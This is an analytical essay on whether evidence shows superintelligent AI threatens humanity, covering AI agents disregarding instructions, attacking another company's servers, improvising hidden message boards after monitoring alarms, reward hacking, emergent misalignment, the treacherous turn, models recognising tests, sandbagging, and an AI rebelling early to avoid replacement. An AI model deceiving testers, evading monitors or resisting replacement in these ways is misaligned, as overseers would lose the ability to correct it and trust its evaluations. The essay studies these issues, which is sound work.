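Faulty rewards can produce misaligned goals, so tracing misbehaviour to a faulty reward does not show that it is harmless. A tendency to seek high scores that persists through days of obstacles and overrides clear instructions works much like a goal, and not one that OpenAI intended. Yudkowsky and Soares say training will produce such unintended goals. Their claim that such a goal would lead a more capable system to kill us is a separate one.

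### What the theorists predicted

Some defenders of the claim that superintelligent AI threatens humanity say recent events have confirmed their theory. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would resist shutdown and acquire resources whatever their goals, and Bostrom gave his own list of such aims in 2012. No AI system of that time could have blackmailed anyone. Theorists who describe a behaviour years before anyone sees it deserve more credit than those who explain it afterwards, because they can't have fitted their theory to the facts.

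How much more credit a theory deserves for a successful prediction depends on whether other theories predicted the same thing. Someone who thought that training would reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intended should have been surprised by all three bodies of evidence. Someone who expected chatbots to copy human faults should have been surprised only by the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence therefore counts heavily against the first view and only slightly against critics who expect AI to have human-like drives, such as Barnett and his co-authors.

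A further complication is that warnings about AI may have helped to produce some of the behaviour they describe. The models' training text includes a great deal of writing about AIs that deceive people and resist shutdown. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the effect of such writing in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. More stories of misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra text about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

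The theorists' record has gaps as well. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident, and no prominent theory had predicted it. Some of the July agents' behaviour also fits the theory rather badly. METR found that many of them risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately gave them up, to get information for the others. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent whose only goals were to pass its own test and to keep running until it had wouldn't have volunteered. The agents may have treated copies of themselves as partners, and a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some cases. But both explanations came after the event, which is what Barnett and colleagues complain about.

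These studies are also a problem for people who expect a treacherous turn, because the models misbehaved while they were weak, and were caught. They can reply that only models that hide their misbehaviour badly get caught. That may be true, but if both good and bad behaviour in weak systems fit the prediction, neither supports it.

### Whether developers can correct these failures

Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which developers notice faults in AI systems and fix them, and several experiments support this. Wang's team at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment that bad examples had caused. MacDiarmid's team told its model during training that cheating was acceptable in the exercises it was given. The model still cheated, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because cheating no longer implied anything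 about what sort of assistant it was.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 to reason about a written set of rules against covert action. Across 26 tests unlike those used in training, its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model was also better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may be limited to situations it recognises as tests.

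Training that corrects a model's misbehaviour in one setting doesn't always correct it in others. When MacDiarmid's team applied ordinary safety training, which consists mostly of conversations, the model became well behaved in conversation but remained misaligned when carrying out tasks. Researchers who had tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is less encouraging than the laboratory results. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an internal software store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the agents' activity crashed the store, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, closed the route they had used, and started again on 7 July with an empty copy. By the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. The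 episode shows that developers may have a clear warning and not recognise what it means. It doesn't show that retraining would have failed, because OpenAI had repaired the environment but hadn't retrained the agents.

A fault that developers can train out once they find it is much less dangerous than one they can't. But most of these corrections depended on somebody knowing what to look for. Wang's team knew its model was misaligned because they had made it so. With a superintelligence, developers would have to find faults that nobody had planted, in a system that might understand their tests better than they did.

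### From cheating on a test to fatal success

There is strong evidence that present AI systems sometimes act against instructions. Researchers at several organizations have found this behaviour under controlled conditions in models from every major developer they tested, and it has now happened on the servers of a company that had no part in any test. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. Summerfield and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing methods weren't rigorous enough to settle whether AI systems scheme. Their caution about hidden motives is still justified, but we can establish that the July agents knew their instructions and disregarded them without a theory of motives.

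This tendency supports the threat claim only if it survives the improvements that developers make on the way to superintelligence. Some evidence suggests that it gets worse as systems become more capable. Hadshar cites experiments in which larger language models flattered their users more and expressed a wish to avoid shutdown more often. In another experiment she cites, more capable agents departed further, sometimes quite suddenly, from the intended goal when their designers had specified it badly. But Schoen's and Wang's results suggest that training can outpace the problem, at least in systems that people can still examine.

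Misbehaviour in present systems is only weak evidence that developers will be unable to correct such failures by the time they build a superintelligence, because engineers usually meet a fault before they learn to fix it. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone puts the chance of this at 20%. Suppose also that failures like those since 2023 were 90% likely if developers will still be unable to correct them, and 60% likely if developers will succeed in time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the 20% to about 27%. Someone who had expected today's models to behave perfectly would have to revise their estimate much more.

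The misbehaviour would also have to grow into something humanity could not survive. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and some of them would not send a misleading email. A more capable system with the same tendency might take over far more computers to pass a harder test, as Bostrom's pi-calculating AI would. Or it might notice that it had already done enough to pass, which the July agents failed to do. Researchers trying to decide between these predictions face Steel's extrapolator's circle, because they would need to know in advance how a superintelligence resembles the agents they have.

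This evidence doesn't show that such a system would win. Over the days that METR studied, hundreds of agents with large budgets never found the general method they were looking for to fool the scorer. Most had stopped running by early 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it may be the last. That fear is reasonable, but it is a forecast about agents more capable than those in the July records.

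## Whether good behaviour in tests is evidence of safety

OpenAI learned something from its July test because the agents misbehaved. Most tests of AI models turn up nothing so alarming, which reassures many people. They propose testing each new system on realistic problems in a closed environment and releasing it once it has behaved well often enough. People come to trust most machines this way, but Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the method could fail completely for an AI with goals of its own.

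### The treacherous turn

Suppose an AI wants something its developers would object to, and is clever enough to know they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. Its best plan is to behave well until nobody can stop it. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts remaking the world to suit its own goals.

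*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the idea with *King Lear*. Lear divides his kingdom according to how much each of his three daughters says she loves him. The elder two make extravagant speeches, receive the land, and later turn him out. The test couldn't separate love from ambition, since an ambitious daughter had every reason to make a loving speech. (Cordelia, who did love him, refused to make one and failed.)

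"This system is safe" and "this system is safe until it can overpower us" predict the same result for every test run while people are still in control. As with green and grue emeralds, more tests of the same kind won't change the odds between the two hypotheses. Goodman could set "grue" aside because people had never used it to make predictions, but "honest until cheating is worthwhile" is harder to set aside because it describes many embezzlers, whose employers had seen years of clean accounts.

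Bostrom adds that an AI could also defeat a test by deliberately failing the harder tasks, so that its developers think it is too weak to be dangerous, or by malfunctioning in a way that misleads them into trusting its successor too much. In one of his examples, the AI deceives no one in the early stages, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong during its tests. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it gives helpful answers and earns him money because it knows no other way to please him. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would make him happy more reliably.

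### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In his 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the philosopher John Danaher compared Bostrom's argument to a defence of belief in God.

That defence is a reply to the problem of evil. If God is all-powerful and perfectly good, he wouldn't allow suffering unless it was necessary for some greater good. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering unseen in a forest fire. He argued that its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, which is evidence against God. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably". They say humans know too little about good and evil to judge what reasons God might have.

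Danaher thinks Bostrom rejects the same kind of inference. An AI seems benevolent in test after test, and the critic infers that it probably is benevolent. Bostrom answers that the AI could be following a plan too long and too devious for us to detect.

The sceptical theists' reply creates a problem for moral decisions. Danaher describes someone who finds a child tied to a tree in a wood, bleeding to death. That person should obviously help, but anyone who believes that the suffering might be necessary for a greater good has no basis for being sure of that. According to Danaher, people who accept the treacherous turn face a smaller version of this problem, confined to what they can infer about AI. If an AI could hide its intelligence, perhaps one already has. IBM's Watson, which won a television quiz in 2011, might be biding its time. Even years of benefits from an AI wouldn't show that it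 was good for us in the long run.

Danaher offers two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that the treacherous turn leads to absurd suspicions, so we should drop or revise the idea and keep trusting careful tests. The other is that the suspicions are reasonable, so we should shut down all AI research and hope it isn't too late.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström at first thought the comparison unfair, because sceptical theists say that we are in this hopeless position now, whereas Bostrom was writing about an AI that did not yet exist. But the passage about Watson unsettled him, and he admitted he didn't know what to make of it. Kaj Sotala, who studies AI risk, objected that people knew enough about how existing systems worked to be confident that none was yet capable of such deception. Danaher conceded, in a summary published by the technology-ethics institute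 IEET, that he had pushed the point too far. He still thought that we would have no good idea what to look for when a system did become capable of it.

Sotala's reply was good in 2015 but is weaker now. Engineers built Watson from parts whose functions they understood, and nobody can give a comparable account of a large language model.

Danaher's first conclusion relies on his claim that Bostrom is only applying Hume's doubt about induction to AI. But Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction and gives us no particular reason to expect tomorrow to be different. Bostrom gives a specific reason to distrust good behaviour by something that may know it is being tested and would benefit from passing. Health inspectors visit restaurants unannounced for the same reason, and they can do so without doubting induction in general.

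The second conclusion is also too strong, because deception may be very improbable even if nobody can rule it out. To plan a deception, a system needs a lasting goal, an understanding of its situation and the ability to hide what it is doing, and researchers can look for evidence of each.

Another criticism of sceptical theism is more awkward for defenders of the threat claim. Danaher cites Rob Lovering's argument that sceptical theism undermines the case for God as well as the case against, because every argument for God's existence relies on some claim about what God would do. Likewise, someone who says that a superintelligence's plans are wholly beyond our understanding cannot justifiably be confident that it would want our resources. Defenders have to hold that parts of its conduct are predictable and explain which parts.

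### The charge that any result confirms the threat

If misbehaviour shows that an AI is dangerous, and good behaviour shows that it is hiding something, then no test could count against the threat claim. Yudkowsky himself has described this fault in an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of many accused witches. A woman denounced by her neighbours was considered guilty if she fled, and also if she stayed, because the devil was said to have stopped her from leaving.

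The error is one of arithmetic. Write D for "the system is dangerous" and M for "it misbehaves in the test". By the law of total probability:

P(D) = P(D | M) × P(M) + P(D | not M) × P(not M)

The tester's probability of danger before the test equals the average of the two probabilities the tester might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If one of those two is higher than the starting probability, the other has to be lower. Anyone who would take misbehaviour as evidence of danger must therefore take good behaviour as some evidence of safety.

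Suppose a tester initially thinks a system has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and tests reveal misbehaviour in 20% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 are dangerous and 60 of those misbehave in tests, while 700 are safe and 35 of those misbehave. Misbehaviour therefore raises the probability that a system is dangerous to 63% (60 of 95), and a clean result lowers it to 26.5% (240 of 905).

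Misbehaviour shifts this tester's estimate by 33 percentage points and a clean result shifts it by only 3.5, but this difference doesn't make the tester biased. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way, and here fewer than one test in ten reveals misbehaviour.

The size of each effect depends on how often the two kinds of system misbehave. All the rates in this table are invented, and the tester always starts at 30%.

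| Dangerous systems that misbehave | Safe systems that misbehave | Probability of danger after misbehaviour | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 63% | 26.5% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 90% | 29.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |

A pessimist who accepts the rates in the middle row can, without contradiction, treat one bad result as nearly decisive and one good result as almost no evidence. In the bottom row, both kinds of system are equally likely to produce clean results, and therefore equally likely to misbehave, so neither outcome is evidence about safety. Someone who accepts those rates can't cite the attack on Hugging Face to support the threat claim.

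An Econlib post illustrates the rule with an everyday example, in which failing to notice your friend in a room is evidence that he isn't there. The evidence is weaker if the two of you are playing hide-and-seek.

Passing a test would be evidence of danger if dangerous systems passed more often than safe ones. This is conceivable, because a safe but clumsy system might make honest mistakes that a careful schemer would avoid. But failing would then be evidence of safety, and the blackmail results reassured hardly anyone who fears a treacherous turn.

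### The rule of three

A long run of clean tests can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate. If a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, that chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, since a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty.

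That is a modest assurance for a product people use constantly. A million clean tests would put the failure rate below three in a million, which still allows up to 1,500 failures a day if a company's models do 500 million runs a day. To be equally confident that failures average no more than one a day, the company would need 1.5 billion clean tests.

The rule also applies only to cases like the ones in the test. If a bank's guards have stolen nothing on 3,000 nights with the vault locked, the bank can be fairly confident about the next locked night, but it has learned much less about what they would do if somebody left the vault open. Similarly, developers who test an AI that they can switch off see only how it behaves while they have that control. They can't test what it would do if it could overpower everyone, because they would have to give it the opportunity.

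Repeating a test helps only if each result adds new evidence. With the rates in the first example, ten independent clean results would lower the tester's estimate from 30% to about 7%. If a system that passes once will always pass, the first clean result lowers the estimate to 26.5% and the other nine don't change it.

### Models that recognise tests

Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that models sometimes recognise a test, and that some write in their reasoning that the situation looks staged. A model can do this without a secret plan, because its training data includes a lot of writing about tests, and an invented company whose emails happen to reveal a scandal looks like a test.

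A model that recognises a test may still behave badly. It might treat the test as a story and play the villain. The July agents knew they were taking a test and broke into another company's servers to pass it. But recognition can ruin the evidence even if it only sometimes improves behaviour. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it believes are real, but recognises three quarters of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in 5% of tests, as often as the safe systems in the example above. This moves the tester from the top row of the table to the bottom one, although the model is just as dangerous.

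Testers can respond by making tests hard to tell from ordinary use. They can build tests from records of real use, or monitor the model at work. They can also compare how the model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't, and a large difference would be a bad sign. These methods work best for everyday misbehaviour. A very capable system would know that its developers were unlikely to leave it a real chance to seize power, so it would have good reason to suspect that any such chance was a test.

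### One attempt or many checkpoints

Yudkowsky and Soares think that tests on weaker systems can't settle whether a superintelligence is safe, because the decisive case will come only once. Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains their point with a spacecraft. If a landing fails, the engineers lose a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars but can try again, whereas a failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to make another attempt.

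Other people expect many chances to step in. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve us because it would depend on people for electricity and chips, much as we depend on plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers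 off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. They expect that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This is plausible, but they infer much of it from the definition of superintelligence, which covers only intellectual tasks. Part of the dispute is whether such an AI could keep power stations running without staff, or store copies of itself where nobody would find them.

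They think the first checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, is more promising. People would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, although new abilities often surprise developers. Competing companies would also have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, asked for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading AI companies joined. That is rather weak evidence about what they would do after a serious accident, because there hadn't been one by then. Recognising the danger may be harder than getting companies to agree. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff had a warning about their agents and saw no need to stop the test.

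Both sides can agree that the first time an AI could win against humanity will come only once, but they disagree about how much people will have learned by then. The long transition that Barnett and colleagues expect would help against a treacherous turn only if some treacherous AIs revealed their treachery early.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, gives a reason to think that an AI might try to take over even when it has only a slim chance of success. If several AIs are each preparing to take over, one that waits may find that another has moved first. An AI might also want only enough independence to protect itself from stronger rivals. The prospect of being replaced by a newer model could also give it a reason to act early. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has a 5% chance of success today and would have an 80%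 chance in two years, but has only a 5% chance of still being in use by then. Waiting gives it a 4% chance overall, so it does better to act now, although the attempt will probably fail where people can see it.

If dangerous goals were common, gradual deployment should produce some failed rebellions, so a long period without any would be real evidence of safety, though weaker than it looked. Bostrom suggests that an AI might expect its successor to have the same goals, in which case it would lose little by waiting to rebel. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same choice, so a million well-behaved copies might be hardly more evidence than one. Sotala doesn't find early rebellions reassuring, since an AI that acted too soon could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

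### Evidence other than behaviour

Good behaviour in tests can't distinguish an AI that is safe from one that is safe only until it becomes powerful, so researchers need other evidence that can. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares the possible kinds of evidence to four reasons for believing that a robber won't steal a diamond. He might be an infant, he might be someone who doesn't steal, he might be in jail, or the head of the security company might vouch for the diamond's safety.

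An AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever it wants. Tests of ability can therefore support a claim of safety that tests of conduct can't, provided the AI isn't failing on purpose. Developers can make deliberate failure harder by training the AI on the task before they test it. This argument doesn't apply to a superintelligence, and the argument that an AI is safe because it is confined depends on whether people could build something that would hold a superintelligence.

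Researchers can also study a network's inner workings, an approach called interpretability. A helpful AI and one that is helpful only for now might give identical answers for different reasons, and those reasons might leave traces in the network's calculations. In 2025 Anthropic tested such methods by planting a goal in a model and asking four teams who didn't know the goal to find it. Three succeeded. A goal that developed by accident in a more capable model could be much harder to find. Swoboda and colleagues warn that researchers can arrive at a plausible but wrong interpretation of a network, and Bostrom expected a clever enough AI to disguise its thinking as well as its actions. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Meinke and colleagues (2024) sketched how developers might combine tests with interpretability to argue that a model isn't scheming. They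 acknowledged that scientists did not agree on what evidence would justify the assumptions behind such arguments.

Another approach starts from the training process. Many possible networks would score about equally well in training, and some of them would be dangerous. If the dangerous ones were a tiny fraction of the total, and training didn't favour them, a developer would have grounds for confidence before running any test. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops an argument of this kind for an AI that only makes predictions and has no stake in what happens. The paper's safety theorem depends on harmful predictors being rare among those with about the same error. The paper gives a general argument for this but has not yet established it for specific threats. A proof would apply only to systems that met its assumptions, and developers would have to check whether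 theirs did. If so, they would have a reason to think "safe until powerful" unlikely from the start, which a record of good behaviour cannot give them.

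## Whether the evidence yields a probability and how much is needed to act

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone has a deductive proof that it threatens humanity, and many of the people advising them offer a probability instead. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years was "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that the presenter could only say "Wow", and complains that hardly anyone asked where the figure came from.

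The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI are guesses and that governments shouldn't base policy on them. They made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reissued in 2026.

### No reference class, theory or track record

Most risk estimates come from past frequencies. An insurer estimates your chance of a car crash from how often similar drivers, your reference class, have crashed. Choosing a different class of drivers might change the estimate by 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, the choice of class determines the estimate. Counting the animals that cleverer species have displaced gives a high figure, while counting the inventions that people once feared would end the world gives zero, and both counts may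 be correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a matter of degree. No country had ever left the eurozone when Greece nearly did in 2015, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. They think extinction by AI is much less like any past event. In their view, we can learn nothing from past extinctions and industrial revolutions about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

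A forecaster who doesn't know how often an event has happened might still calculate its probability from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. The attempts Narayanan and Kapoor know of to do this for AI concern computing power. These attempts assume, for instance, that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, and they don't address whether people could control that AI.

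That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record on other subjects would justify much trust. If someone who had correctly predicted many elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it.

This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as a measurement. Evidence can still raise or lower an estimate, even if nobody can say where the estimate should start. But people whose estimates start far apart will stay far apart, even if they agree on how strong the evidence is.

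### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a statistical reason why success on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone's estimates of rare disasters are reliable. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Under a logarithmic rule, which scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

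The number is so large because the example spreads the true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the two forecasters agree on all the rest. The better forecaster gains about 0.0025 points on average on those rare questions, or 0.000025 points over all the questions. Luck makes scores vary by about 0.3 points from one question to the next. Averaging over a hundred million questions divides that variation by ten thousand, to 0.00003, which is about the size of the difference between the forecasters.

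Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such a bias is "simply empirically undetectable", but whether it can be detected depends on the test. In their example, the two people answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect them alike, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough to detect the bias. If the examiners asked only about events rarer than 1%, they would need roughly a thousand. If the true chances were all close to one in a million, 300 independent forecasts of 1% without a single event would show, by the rule of three, that the forecaster's estimates were too high.

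So people can detect exaggerated estimates of rare events if they can collect hundreds of them, as with dam failures. They can't do this for human extinction, and skill at forecasting dam failures may be no more useful for forecasting extinction than skill at forecasting elections. The example of the aliens is the stronger objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are also too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. They think the logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up. It imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to lean towards the high end of their range.

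The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.01%, her best answer under the rule is the average, about 1%. That is also the right figure for a decision, since someone who faced many such risks would suffer the disaster in about 1% of them. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates. That may settle who has the burden of proof, but anyone who corrects an estimate only for upward errors will end up with one that is too low.

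### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to produce such estimates ran from June to October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to answer questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Because no one could check the extinction forecasts until 2100, the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining expert knowledge with forecasting skill would make the two groups converge.

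| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts and superforecasters didn't converge and that few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasion. In comments below the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own argument. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median reflects the views of those willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers.

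When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its staff thought the tournament's participants were less affected by the wording, because they had more considered views or more practice with probabilities. That is likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be large enough to eliminate the difference between the two medians.

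By 2025 the Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. On four measures of AI progress, however, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if we trust either group, it should be the superforecasters, because experts usually forecast worse in their own fields. These results give little support to that preference for AI.

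These results don't support the experts' 3% either. People who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. The participants who best predicted one another's answers gave lower risks, but this is weak evidence. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so those with views near the middle of a group will find it easy to predict.

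Newer surveys show a similar spread of opinion. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can take a 1% risk seriously and still think that people who put it at 20% are overstating it.

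Field also found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", and that those who knew least about safety research worried least. He infers that ignorance of the arguments helps to explain the scepticism. Scepticism could just as well explain the ignorance, since people who find a danger credible are more likely to read about it. Only about 10% of the people he wrote to answered, and those who were worried may have been more willing to reply.

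### Why people put numbers on it anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. These are claims about probability, so it is fair to ask how small "negligible" is and how much they think restrictions would raise the risk.

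Hickman gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, he would raise his estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand risk of extinction after it already gives one in a hundred thousand, which is ten times his original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it helps her case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

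She also cites a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Forecasters gave it 34% in mid-December 2021, when many commentators dismissed the idea, and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. This shows a crowd can forecast a war fairly well without an agreed reference class. But the forecasters had satellite pictures of troops and a record of earlier Russian invasions, and they learned the answer within weeks. Nothing comparable exists for extinction, though forecasters can practice the same way on earlier signs of trouble, such as whether AI agents attack another company this year.

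Some Bayesians go further and argue that nobody can avoid using a probability. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's beliefs by the bets they would accept. If you refuse to pay $1 to insure against a loss of $100, you are acting as if the chance of that loss were below 1%, even if you say you don't know the chance. By the same reasoning, a government that does nothing about superintelligence is acting as if the risk were too small to justify acting.

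The argument is sound, but a refusal shows only whether somebody's probability is above or below a threshold. It doesn't show how they feel about not knowing the odds. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of red and black balls. One holds equal numbers of each, and the mixture in the other is unknown. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and no single probability of drawing red from the second can explain both choices. Philosophers disagree about whether these people are irrational or reasonably cautious.

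### Belief and Plausibility

One way to show how much is unknown is to report more than one number. Lohn (2026) uses a die to illustrate this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. You have seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your Belief that a star will come up, in Lohn's terms, is one in six. Only two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six. If you assumed the hidden sides were like the visible ones, you would put the probability at one in three.

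He would ask each expert how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much remains unknown, with the three answers adding up to 100%. The probability is then the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence on either side. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of sceptics had put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and a group of worried forecasters had put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have seen equally little evidence for a catastrophe:

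| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

He doesn't claim that this is what they thought. The concerned group gave weight to the way more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics believed that sweeping changes usually come slowly, so each side probably did see some evidence that the other discounted. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The two groups may therefore have disagreed less about the facts than about how far to trust reasoning like Bostrom's.

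Lohn also shows that combining two experts' percentages can give very different results depending on what they mean by the remainder. Suppose two independent experts tell a minister that they are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each has no idea about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%, because the chance that neither has good grounds is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. If each is confident of safety for the rest, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict.

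The method has serious difficulties. In the table, the concerned group's 25% rests on only 0.2 percentage points of evidence, and moving 0.05 points from "against" to "for" would double that figure to 50%. The rules for combining experts' opinions can also give badly wrong results. In a standard example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, while each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. One of the rules Lohn uses would make the tumour certain. Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes and says experts would still be trying to quantify what nobody knows.

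He suggests that very high Plausibility might push governments to do more about AI. But any poorly understood danger will be highly plausible in his sense, because nobody has evidence against it, so high Plausibility alone can't justify spending money on a danger. His questions are still worth asking, because a minister can learn from the answers whether more research could change an expert's mind.

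### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard of evidence

Scientists seldom wait for certainty before they accept a claim. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure they need to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A manufacturer should demand much stronger evidence before concluding that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than before concluding that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

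Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the claim that it is 3%, and must have decided that the evidence for that claim was good enough. Jeffrey's division of labour works well when the probability comes from data on thousands of car crashes, but badly when the expert has little evidence.

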